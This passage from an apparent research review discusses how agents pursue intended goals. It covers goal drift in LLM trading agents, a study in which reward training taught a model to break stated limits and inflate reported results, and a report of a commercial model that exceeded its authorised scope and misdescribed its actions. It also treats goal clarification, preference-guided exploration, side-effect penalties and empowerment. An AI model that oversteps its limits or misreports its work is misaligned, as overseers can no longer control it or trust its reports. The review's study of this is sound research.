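GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/B,

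where S is the money in stocks that match the assigned goal, M is the money in the other stocks and B is the total. This gives 0 for a fully correct portfolio, 1 for a fully wrong one and 0.5 for one held entirely in cash. It measures the portfolio at a given moment, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can get back to zero.

When the goal was profit and the pressure lasted 30 quarters, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models all showed no drift apart from small fluctuations. The researchers then gave each newer model the record of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had it continue for ten quarters, still under pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model continued the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the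 assigned goal. Because every model continued the same record, the experiment doesn't show how much the result depends on what GPT-4o mini wrote in that run.

They combined this takeover with a change of goals, this time from low emissions to profit. GPT-4o mini ran the first phase and ten quarters of the second before a newer model replaced it. After a first phase of 32 quarters, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the old ones, even though the prompt explicitly covered existing holdings. In one run that Qwen3-235B handled from the start, it identified two old stocks as prime candidates for sale but kept them because nobody had told it to sell.

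Unsold holdings strongly affect this score. Suppose GPT-4o mini invested equal amounts in low-emission stocks for 42 quarters, and its replacement then made ten investments of the same size that matched its own goal but sold nothing. If prices didn't change, only 10/52 of the portfolio would match the new agent's goal, for a drift score of 0.81. With a first phase of 16 quarters, the same behaviour would score 0.62. Menon and colleagues found higher drift after the longer phase, but some of that difference may reflect the larger portfolio the new agent inherited.

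Inherited drift was less common in a second simulation, in which agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. The assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure favoured treating the sickest first. Drift was scored as the share of insured–uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient came first. When the newer models continued from a record that GPT-4o mini had produced under pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. It is also easier to undo, because the agent can reorder the whole queue at once.

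The emergency room scenario also shows that an agent can have low drift and still behave badly. The score measures only how closely an agent keeps to its assigned goal. An agent with a perfect score would treat an insured patient with a sprained wrist before a dying patient without insurance. Menon and colleagues note that agents that resist drift might also be harder to correct.

### Rewards that ignore a stated limit

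These studies used models that were already trained, so they can't show how training affects how well an agent follows its instructions. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same request. The instructions set limits, such as how much of a service the agent could use, but the reward depended only on the results of the task.

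Shen built the conflict into the tasks. Each one could be completed within the limits, but breaking them earned more. If τ is a complete run, then

max R(τ) over permitted runs < max R(τ) over forbidden runs.

The software let the agent break the limits and recorded every violation. Shen calls a violation profitable if the run earned more than any permitted run could have. The table gives results for tasks with a limited service, each based on 48 attempts. Work is scored from 0 to 1.

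| Measure | Before training | Trained on task reward | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke a limit profitably | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished the task within the limits | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under a tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a generous limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on task reward made the agent better at its job but much worse at respecting limits, so a developer who measured only its output would have seen an improvement. In another kind of task, where the reward depended on reported results, the reported score rose while the repairs actually completed fell from 0.93 to 0.21 under generous limits. On nine service tasks, the original model broke no limits in 36 attempts, while the trained model broke them in 32 of 36.

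The agent can learn to commit profitable violations even when only some of the training tasks contain the conflict. When a quarter of them did, its violation rate rose from 18.8% of attempts early in training to 97.9% after 128 updates. In CoinRun, a few altered levels were enough to weaken a wrong goal, but no task in Shen's mixture gave the agent a reason to heed the limit, because the other three quarters permitted the extra use of the service.

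The remedy was to subtract 1 from the reward of any run that broke the limits. This works in principle if the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking them. In one of Shen's test tasks, the best permitted run earned 0.87 and a run that broke the limits earned 0.91. The penalty reduces that 0.91 to −0.09.

Shen used pairs of tasks that differed only in the stated limit. When given the generous limit, the penalised agent exceeded the tight one, as it was allowed to, in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 68.8% for the original model. This suggests the penalty didn't simply make the agent cautious. In one pair, the penalised agent made 9 requests to the service under the tight limit and 17 under the generous one.

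Adding the penalty later was less effective. Shen continued training an agent that had already learned to break limits, in two ways. On the service tasks, it broke limits in 44 of 48 attempts after more training on task reward and in 34 of 48 after training with the penalty. The agent largely kept the habit through the next stage of training, as the maze agents had kept their old preferences.

How well the penalised training transferred depended on the new task. A penalised agent trained with a single overall allowance was later given a separate allowance for each account. It exceeded these in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the original model and 78 for the agent trained on task reward. Other tests changed the requirements midway, so that an earlier approval no longer applied. The penalised agent completed 89% of these tasks without a violation, the original model 67% and the agent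 trained on task reward 53%. When the permission to use outside services also changed, the penalised agent's rate fell to 56%, the original model's to 42% and the task-reward agent's to 45%. All three agents did all the required work in both tests, so their output alone would not have distinguished them.

Transfer was weaker between different kinds of task. An agent trained with the penalty on repair tasks alone broke limits in 39 of 62 attempts at allocating resources, as often as the original model, while the agent trained on task reward broke them in 46. The penalty's main effect here was to keep training from making the model break limits more often.

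Shen tested one small model and compared single trained policies, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. The penalty also requires a program that detects every violation. Shen could write one because the tasks were designed to be checked this way, but few real workplaces have rules that a program can check so completely. The reward was misspecified, in the sense used for other agents, because it left out limits that the instructions included.

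### Telling the explanations apart

An agent that buys the wrong stock may have misread an unclear instruction, continued a pattern that fills its context, or learned a goal in training that competes with the assigned one. The purchase looks the same in each case. To identify the cause, researchers have to change one possible cause and keep the others fixed.

Menon and colleagues tested whether unclear instructions explained the apparent drift. The original strong prompt told the agent to use its whole "quarterly budget" but did not say whether to sell investments it already owned. They added a sentence saying that existing investments counted too, then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini again, with and without that sentence. GPT-5-mini adhered imperfectly to the goal without the sentence and consistently with it. Most other models drifted about as much or slightly less with it, and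 Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more. The ambiguity therefore explains most of GPT-5-mini's apparent drift but little of the other models'.

The difference between Arike and colleagues' weak and strong prompts is harder to interpret. The strong prompt makes the goal clearer, but it also repeats and emphasises the goal, which might help that goal outweigh a competing one. An agent with only the weak prompt could also reasonably conclude that investors were entitled to a say in the fund's strategy.

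Researchers can test for pattern-following by changing the record of earlier steps. Arike and colleagues deleted the record of the first phase but left the agent its portfolio and system prompt. Drift no longer increased with the length of that phase, so a complicated portfolio wasn't the cause. They then replaced the record with a single token repeated to the same length. Most models drifted far less than with the real record, which suggests that distance from the system prompt matters little.

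They also replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most before were generally the most affected. This is only weak evidence for pattern-following, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant and an agent that copies gibberish can't use its tools. Such an agent gets the maximum drift score even though it is pursuing no other goal, which is closer to a failure of capability.

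In Menon and colleagues' goal reversal test, an agent built up a meaningful record by pursuing profit for 15 quarters, as instructed. The researchers then edited its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, although the thinking version of Claude usually switched. The new instruction was clear and the agents had already shown that they could trade competently, so those that kept maximising profit were most likely following their own record. The pressure in the second phase also favoured profit, which may have contributed.

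A model's general tendency to follow the system prompt does not explain these differences. In a separate test, the system prompt assigned profit as the goal and the first user message asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, yet it was among the models that most readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user in this test, although they had resisted indirect pressure and had switched goals when the system prompt changed.

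If a competing goal from training caused the drift, the amount of drift should depend on which goals conflict. All four models that Arike and colleagues tested did drift more from profit towards low emissions than the other way. While designing the experiment, the researchers also noticed that messages appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty worked best, but they did not measure this. The messages for the two directions were different texts and may not have been equally persuasive, so a fairer comparison would match their strength.

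Shen's experiment isolates the effect of training more directly, because the three versions of the model received the same tasks and instructions. Their different violation rates must therefore come from training, not from unclear wording or an inherited record. But the model may have learned a habit of disregarding limits rather than a goal of its own. For the trading agents, pattern-following is the best-supported explanation for drift after a long first phase or a takeover. A competing goal from training is possible but largely untested.

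### A report about a commercial model

Reports about commercial systems seldom contain enough detail for such comparisons. According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI said on 28 September that it had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before a task was finished, and that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression. OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to withhold the model, but the reports give no failure rates, prompts or training details, so they can't show how often the model exceeded its scope or which of the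 explanations applies. Slightly more detail is available for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute tested in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it sometimes continued after testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope, and sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope before taking it. Unclear instructions probably don't explain those cases. However, the institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

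## Asking people which goal they meant and how close the agent is

When an instruction is unclear, a system can ask the person who gave it what they meant and correct the goal before the agent acts. People can also help during training by judging how close the agent is to its goal. Using these judgments as a reward is risky because people judge a situation partly by what they expect it to lead to.

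### Finding the goal behind the request

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's tea example, the person forgets to ask for good leaves and suggests a plan that involves a ladder the robot can't climb. Their method still treats the plan as evidence of what the person wants. The person believes the plan would work, so if the robot were as they imagine, the plan's final state should include everything they want.

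As before, Gₛ is the stated goal and Gᵢ the intended one, while p is now the person's plan. I_H and D_H are the starting situation and the robot's abilities as the person imagines them. Then

Gₛ ⊆ Gᵢ ⊆ E, where E = T(p, I_H, D_H)

is the outcome that the person expects. Suppose E contains four facts: the robot has made tea, it used water, it used good leaves, and it used the ladder. The person stated only the first. Each of the others may or may not matter to them, which leaves eight possible goals.

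The program doesn't have to find out which of the eight is right. It only needs a plan whose outcome includes everything the person wants, and it can include more. It works as follows:

1. If the robot can't achieve even the stated goal, the program reports that no plan exists.
2. If the robot can achieve everything in E, perhaps by quite different actions, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, the program asks whether the person cares about a particular fact. If they do, it adds the fact to the goal, and gives up if the robot can't achieve the enlarged goal. If they don't, it drops the fact and checks whether the robot can achieve everything that remains, including facts it hasn't asked about. It repeats this until it finds a plan or runs out of facts.

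In the example, the robot can do everything except use the ladder. If the program asks about the ladder first and the person doesn't care, the robot makes tea with water and good leaves. The program doesn't have to ask about the leaves, because this plan satisfies all four goals the person might still have in mind.

The number of questions depends on their order, so the program estimates how useful each question would be. Part of this is the probability that the person wants the fact. Someone who wanted any tea at all would hardly send a robot up a ladder, so a fact is more likely to matter if it explains why the plan is so long. The probability is proportional to

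exp(−β |C(p) − C(p_f)|),

where C(p) is the number of steps in the person's plan. C(p_f) is the number of steps in the shortest plan that would achieve the stated goal and the fact f if the person's beliefs were correct. A larger β assumes that people plan more efficiently. Suppose the person's plan has six steps, and they believe that any tea takes three and tea with good leaves takes six. With β = 1, good leaves get a weight of 1, while water, which adds no steps, gets e⁻³, or about 0.05. The program also favours questions whose answers would settle whether the robot can succeed at all. A poor estimate may lead to extra questions but not to a wrong plan, since in the worst case the program asks about every fact.

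In a more detailed version of the tea task, the program asked 4.2 questions on average over ten runs, and at most 8. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested it on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one fact at random from each goal and randomly altered the description of the robot to represent the person's mistaken beliefs. In 13 of the problems, the program needed no questions because the robot could achieve the whole expected outcome. The savings were smaller in the other problems. One with 55 facts to ask about took 29.3 questions on average, and a block-stacking problem with 8 facts took 7.3 questions.

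These answers were simulated and always correct, so the tests don't show how well people would answer. The method also needs a complete plan from the person and an accurate description of what they believe about the robot, which may be harder to get than a better statement of the goal. It can protect against side effects only if its vocabulary includes them, so it can't ask about a flood if it has no fact for "the floor is dry".

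A goal-conditioned agent could take the repaired goal as its input, but the method would be less reliable with a learned policy. The method repeatedly checks whether the robot can achieve a set of facts, and a planner with a correct model can check this exactly. A learned agent would need an estimate, such as the one from Zhao and colleagues' evaluator, and a wrong estimate could make it reject a goal it can reach or accept one it can't.

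### Using comparisons to choose where to explore

Even with the right goal, an agent has to learn how to reach it. Hindsight relabelling may not be enough if the agent never gets near the goal, and an agent that only looks for new states can waste time on ones that don't help it get there. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* proposes Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), in which people guide the agent's exploration roughly toward the goal.

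A person sees two states that the agent has visited, together with the goal, and chooses the one that looks closer to it. A network uses these answers to learn a closeness score c(s,g), so that the probability of a person choosing s₁ over s₂ is

e^(c(s₁,g)) / [e^(c(s₁,g)) + e^(c(s₂,g))].

The program then picks one of the visited states as a "breadcrumb", with probability proportional to e^(αc(s,g)). The agent returns to that state using its current policy and takes random actions from there, which may bring it closer to the goal.

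Suppose an office robot has visited three places with scores of 2, 1 and 0. With α = 1, it starts exploring from them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With α = 3, the shares are about 95%, 5% and 0.2%, so α controls how much the program relies on the scores.

The policy learns separately, from recorded paths that the training program relabels in hindsight. It learns to copy the actions that led to each relabelled goal. People's answers affect which paths the agent records but not what counts as success.

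This is why wrong answers mainly slow the agent down. If people ranked the three places backwards, the one closest to the goal would have a score of 0, but with α = 1 the robot would still explore from it 9% of the time, so it could still learn a correct route to the goal. If the scores were the reward, the robot would instead learn to stay in the place furthest from the goal.

The delay can still be serious. Reversing the scores makes exploration from the closest place about 7 times rarer with α = 1 and about 400 times rarer with α = 3, in which case a robot with limited training time might never reach the goal. Relabelling can also introduce errors when outcomes depend on luck, so the separation protects the policy only from mistakes in people's answers.

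The researchers tested noisy answers in a small world of four rooms. Random errors slowed learning, but the agent still learned to reach the goal. It also succeeded when they stopped updating the closeness model before the agent reached the goal's room. Random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a mistake that everyone makes, such as ignoring a wall between the robot and the goal, would not.

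### Results from simulated and human answers

The main tests in 2023 used six simulated tasks. A program answered the comparisons using a handwritten measure of distance. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over four training runs. Lower is better, but the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | HuGE | Relabelling without guidance | Reward learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
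| Four rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Opening three things in a kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 |

HuGE did best of the three methods on every task. Its lead over the learned-reward method may not come entirely from keeping people's answers out of the objective, because the learned-reward method also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and a reward model that didn't take the goal as an input. A handwritten reward for getting closer to the goal did well in the four rooms and the maze but failed at stacking, with a final distance of 6.6.

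The researchers also collected 2,678 answers for the kitchen task from 109 volunteers in 13 countries, recruited through acquaintances. They suggested that each person give 30 answers, which took less than two minutes on average. The agent learned better from these answers than from the simulated ones, possibly because people considered things that the handwritten distance left out.

A physical robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 answers from people, and to draw the letter U with 150 answers over about six hours. For both tasks, the researchers first trained the robot on five imperfect demonstrations. The drawing task had no written reward, so two people scored the drawings from 0 to 10.

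### When a reward confuses means and ends

People can judge means even when nobody asks them to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she likes their taste will cook more vegetables, when a healthier ice cream might suit her better.

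They show how badly this can go wrong in an environment with three states. Suppose a robot waits in a lobby for parcels. With probability ε at each step, a courier arrives and the robot opens the door. It can then hold the door open, or take the parcel in and go back to waiting. The reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for an open door because it lets in cold air, and M for getting the parcel inside. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

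Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. The best policy takes each parcel in straight away. One delivery takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them waiting, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the robot averages about 0.19 per step. The worst policy opens the door and holds it open forever, averaging −1 per step.

Now suppose the reward function gives +1 for an open door, because an open door usually leads to a parcel. The other rewards are correct. Taking parcels in now appears to earn 21 per delivery, or 0.21 per step, while holding the door open earns 1 per step. A robot that maximises this reward will choose the worst policy.

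The same mistake does no harm if couriers come more often. With ε = 1/15, a delivery takes 17 steps, and taking parcels in appears to earn 21/17, or about 1.24 per step. That beats holding the door open, so the robot does what the person wants. With M = 20, the mistake changes the robot's choice only if ε is below 1/19.

To describe the confusion more generally, Marklund and colleagues use the value V of a state, which measures how much more reward than average will follow from it under the best policy. In the example with ε = 1/100, the value of an open door is 18.6 higher than that of waiting, and the value of having the parcel inside is 19.8 higher. A reward r̂ confuses means and ends to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

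(1 − β)r + βV.

With these numbers, a β of just over 6% is enough to make the robot hold the door open forever. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, the best policy for r̂ is the worst for the true reward r if M is large enough and ε small enough.

A common way of learning rewards can produce this confusion. People compare short clips of behaviour, and rewards are inferred as if they chose according to the reward within each clip. But they may also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this and each clip shows a single move, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. This assumes unlimited data, comparisons between moves from the same state, and enough comparisons to connect all the states. In the parcel example, the robot would then earn almost as much for each step with the door open as for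 getting the parcel inside. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the failure.

An environment is vulnerable when the states people want are impossible to visit often and there is a promising state that the agent can visit often but that is worth less than average in itself. The proof covers only the three-state example, but similar things have happened in games and simulations. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent was trained on a learned reward to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung because it received reward for being there. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal without ever reaching it.

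### What separating exploration from the objective solves

HuGE asks people which state is closer to the goal, so they judge the means and not the result. If their answers were the reward, the agent could make the same mistake as the cyclist. But HuGE uses the answers only to choose where to explore. In the parcel example, people would correctly say that an open door is closer to "parcel inside" than waiting is. The robot would then explore more often from the open door and discover how to get the parcel in. When someone later asked for "parcel inside", the robot's training would not have rewarded it for stopping at the door.

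So the separation answers the criticism when people supply the final goal separately, unless that goal is only a means to something else. Someone might ask for "door open" and expect the parcel to follow, but the robot would learn only to open the door. Mechergui and Sreedharan's questions could uncover this kind of error, but HuGE takes the goal as given.

The method also ignores undesirable things the agent does on the way to the goal, such as driving through wet paint. Training can be dangerous for a physical robot, because the agent takes random actions from the edge of what it has explored.

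Another option is to keep progress in the reward but count only changes in it. Marklund and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell with a 1999 method for rewarding progress without changing which policies are best. In simplified form, the agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount when it moves back. A robot holding the door open would gain nothing by continuing to hold it. The designer must still recognise that people are judging progress, and still needs a correct reward for the final goal.

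### Learning from preferences about safety

People can also judge what an agent should avoid on the way to its goal. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, start from the idea that people with different goals often agree about what is unsafe. If a program learned one reward from everyone's preferences and added it to the reward for a new task, the learned reward would also reflect where those people wanted the agent to go, especially if one group supplied most of the answers.

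Lin and Brown therefore use the preferences to limit the agent's behaviour. They train a range of "skills", which are policies that fit the preferences of different kinds of user. A second policy then chooses among these skills to earn as much reward as possible on the new task. If all the skills avoid unsafe actions, any combination of them should too.

The researchers tested two versions in six simulated environments. On average, the agents' safety violations were 2% and 3% of those of an agent trained on the task reward alone. The agents earned 92% and 93% as much task reward as a method that knew the true safety rule. On the goal-reaching task, both earned 98% as much reward as that method, but their violations were 7% and 17% of those of the agent trained on task reward alone. The figure for the method that knew the rule was 4%.

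A program generated the preferences for these tests. When Lin and Brown reversed some of them at random, task performance hardly changed, but safety got worse. This differs from HuGE, where random errors slow the agent down. Lin and Brown's method uses the preferences to determine which actions the agent can take, so errors can allow unsafe ones.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method designed to avoid unsafe behaviour during training as well. DROPJ first builds a simulator from recordings of past behaviour. A person explores the simulator, making some mistakes on purpose, and then compares pairs of clips. They say whether each clip is safe, and choose between the two on other grounds only if both are. A choice based on safety gets a label of 1 and any other choice gets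 0.75, so safety has more influence on the learned reward.

DROPJ was tested on a car-racing game with no goal input. The person spent about 5 minutes driving in the simulator and 66 minutes answering 500 questions. In ten test drives, the car left the road significantly less often than cars trained on preferences without reasons. It also drove more cautiously and earned less reward for covering the track.

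Unlike HuGE, DROPJ makes the learned reward the agent's objective, so wrong answers can change that objective. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car stayed on the road almost as well as before. But it failed once more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong.

The agent never left the real track during training, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. However, the simulator relied on recordings of 600 drives in the original game, and the researchers took some unsafe actions on purpose so that the simulator would include them. For a physical robot, someone would have to find records of past accidents or stage some safely.

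## Keeping other goals reachable: side effects and assistance

An agent that learns from people's answers can protect only what somebody thought to ask about. Some methods therefore leave the full intention unknown and reward the agent for keeping many possible goals achievable. Researchers have used this idea to discourage side effects, by having the agent preserve its own ability to do other tasks. They have also used it to build assistants meant to increase what a person can do.

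### A reward for tasks that may come later

One way to prevent damage is to reward an agent for being able to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that this fails when the task requires an irreversible action. Once an agent has broken eggs to make an omelette, it can no longer return to its starting state, so it loses no further reward by setting the kitchen on fire.

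They start from the idea that a broken vase matters because someone may later want the agent to do something with it. They treat the current task as the first of two. The second is unknown and begins in whatever state the first one leaves behind. In each state s, the agent receives an extra reward,

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state, and has probability F(i). Krakovna and colleagues draw the goal from all possible states with equal probability. Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the best policy needs to get from s to the goal, so Vᵢ is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, as if the task could stop at any step. The weight β sets how much the future tasks matter.

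Suppose the office robot has to reach the printer, and ten later tasks are equally likely. Three of them need a vase that stands on the direct route. The direct route takes four moves and breaks the vase on the second, while the detour takes eight. For simplicity, assume that every task that is still possible is always five steps away, so with γ = 0.9 each has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Going around the vase keeps the average over the ten tasks at 0.59. Breaking it lowers the average to 0.7 × 0.59, or about 0.41. The vase is still whole at the start of the direct route, so the agent earns about 0.45β in total on that route, compared with 0.59β for going around.

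| Route | Reward for reaching the printer | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, breaking the vase | 0.66 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Round the vase | 0.43 | 1.02 | 2.20 |

The robot goes round once β exceeds about 1.6. A very large β can keep an agent from completing its task, because some tasks can't be done without giving up options. For instance, an agent that collects coins can't put them back. Krakovna and colleagues therefore choose the largest β with which the agent still completes its task.

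### Interfering with other people's plans

This reward depends on which tasks remain possible, no matter who or what made the others impossible. Suppose a colleague is about to eat a sandwich, and three of the ten later tasks need the sandwich. The robot loses the reward for those three tasks if it does nothing, but keeps it if it takes the sandwich away.

Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. To test for one, they remove the reward for the current task, leaving only the extra reward. They then compare every policy with a baseline policy, which represents what happens by default, such as the agent doing nothing. An interference incentive exists if any policy earns more than the baseline.

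Their simplest example has two states, which could stand for "food uneaten" and "food eaten". The agent can let the first turn into the second, which is irreversible, or prevent it. Preventing it earns more whenever

F(uneaten) > (1 − γ) F(eaten).

With γ = 0.9, the agent has a reason to interfere unless "eaten" is at least ten times as likely as "uneaten" to be the next goal. If both are equally likely, it will take the food.

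The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary copy of itself. After T steps the agent is in state s, and a program works out the state s′ that the baseline policy would have reached from the same start in the same time. For each future task, the program imagines one agent setting off from s and another from s′, and gives the reward only once both have arrived:

Vᵢ(s,s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))].

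If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be whole and the sandwich would be gone. So the robot still loses three tasks if it breaks the vase, but it can't earn any reward for the three tasks that need the sandwich.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes every interference incentive in a deterministic environment. The later of the two arrivals can't come before the imaginary copy's, so no policy can earn more than the policy of following the baseline exactly. The proof takes the baseline as given. The method also removes the gain from interfering without necessarily adding a penalty. If taking the sandwich doesn't affect the other seven tasks, the extra reward is the same whether or not the robot takes it, and the robot leaves the sandwich alone only if taking it would use extra time.

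Chance events complicate the comparison. Suppose a colleague walks through the room and knocks over the vase on 10% of visits. The robot shouldn't get in the colleague's way on those visits, and it shouldn't break the vase itself on the other 90%. To do both, the robot would have to predict whether the colleague will knock over the vase on a given visit. A simulator can replay the same random events with a different policy, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside simulators.

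### Results in grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it, and the agent can interfere by moving the dish off the belt. In Vase, the shortest path runs into a vase. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way and may get it stuck in a corner. In the other two worlds, the agent can collect coins faster by leaving boxes where it can't retrieve them.

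The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and of side effects for the rest.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
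| Future tasks with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return to the start worked only in Vase, the one world with side effects where the agent could complete its task without doing anything irreversible. The exact version of the future-task reward with a baseline avoided every problem, but it ran out of memory in the largest world. The learned version, which estimates the values with a goal-conditioned network, still caused about a third of the side effects in that world. The baseline was easy to define in these worlds because the agent could always stay put.

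### Helping a person without guessing the goal

An assistant can apply the same idea to somebody else's goals. Assistants commonly infer what a person wants from their actions and then help with that, which goes wrong when the inference does. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", have the assistant increase the person's control over their surroundings instead. They measure this control by empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005:

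E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s).

Here A is a sequence of T actions and S_T is the state that follows. The mutual information I measures how much an observer learns about the final state from knowing the actions, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the result of every action is predictable with certainty, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can reach 4 states has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach 8 has 3.

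In one of Du and colleagues' illustrations, a robot can open four doors for a person. It needs to open only two, because one of the others is too small for the person and the last leads to a place that is already accessible. The assistant's reward is

R = R_original + c × E_human,

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

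Du and colleagues first tried this in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, who moves straight towards a goal when possible. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
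|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

The assistants that inferred goals failed by putting a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block and took no further actions that could correct the mistake. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but took longer, so inference is better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct.

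The researchers also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. A trained copilot could change the player's commands. Computing empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so they estimated it from the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random runs. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained with this estimate as an extra reward, and 17% of the time with one trained without it. During training, both copilots received a reward for landing at the right place, although they couldn't see where it was. The study therefore supports adding empowerment to a task reward, but provides less evidence about using it alone. When the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

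### Learning empowerment from experience

Random runs give poor estimates of empowerment when there are many possible futures. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses neural networks to estimate it instead. The paper also measures effective empowerment, the influence a person's actions have under the policy the person actually follows, rather than the most control the person could have.

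The method learns three representations, which are lists of numbers that the networks produce:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the future that follows from state s, the robot's action a_R and the person's action a_H.
- φ′(s, a_R) represents the future when the person's action is unknown.
- ψ(g) represents a state g that occurs later.

Training is contrastive. The networks receive a batch of recorded situations and later states, and learn to give a high score to each situation paired with the state that really followed it and low scores to the other pairings. The score is the inner product of the two lists. The robot then learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

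r = [φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)]ᵀ ψ(g).

If the networks have learned perfectly, this equals

log [ P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R) ]

plus a constant that doesn't change which policy is best.

Suppose a person at a fork goes left half the time and right half the time. If both doors are open, left leads to the kitchen and right to the library. Seeing the person go left raises the probability of "kitchen" from 0.5 to 1, so the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If both doors are locked, the person ends up in the corridor either way, and the reward is log 1, or 0. The robot therefore learns to open the doors. However, if the person always goes left, the reward is 0 even with the doors open, because their action was already certain. Effective empowerment can therefore undervalue help for a person with fixed habits.

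Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and what the person gains. With J for the person's average reward and k for how consistently the person picks better actions, their result amounts to

J ≥ (e/k) √E.

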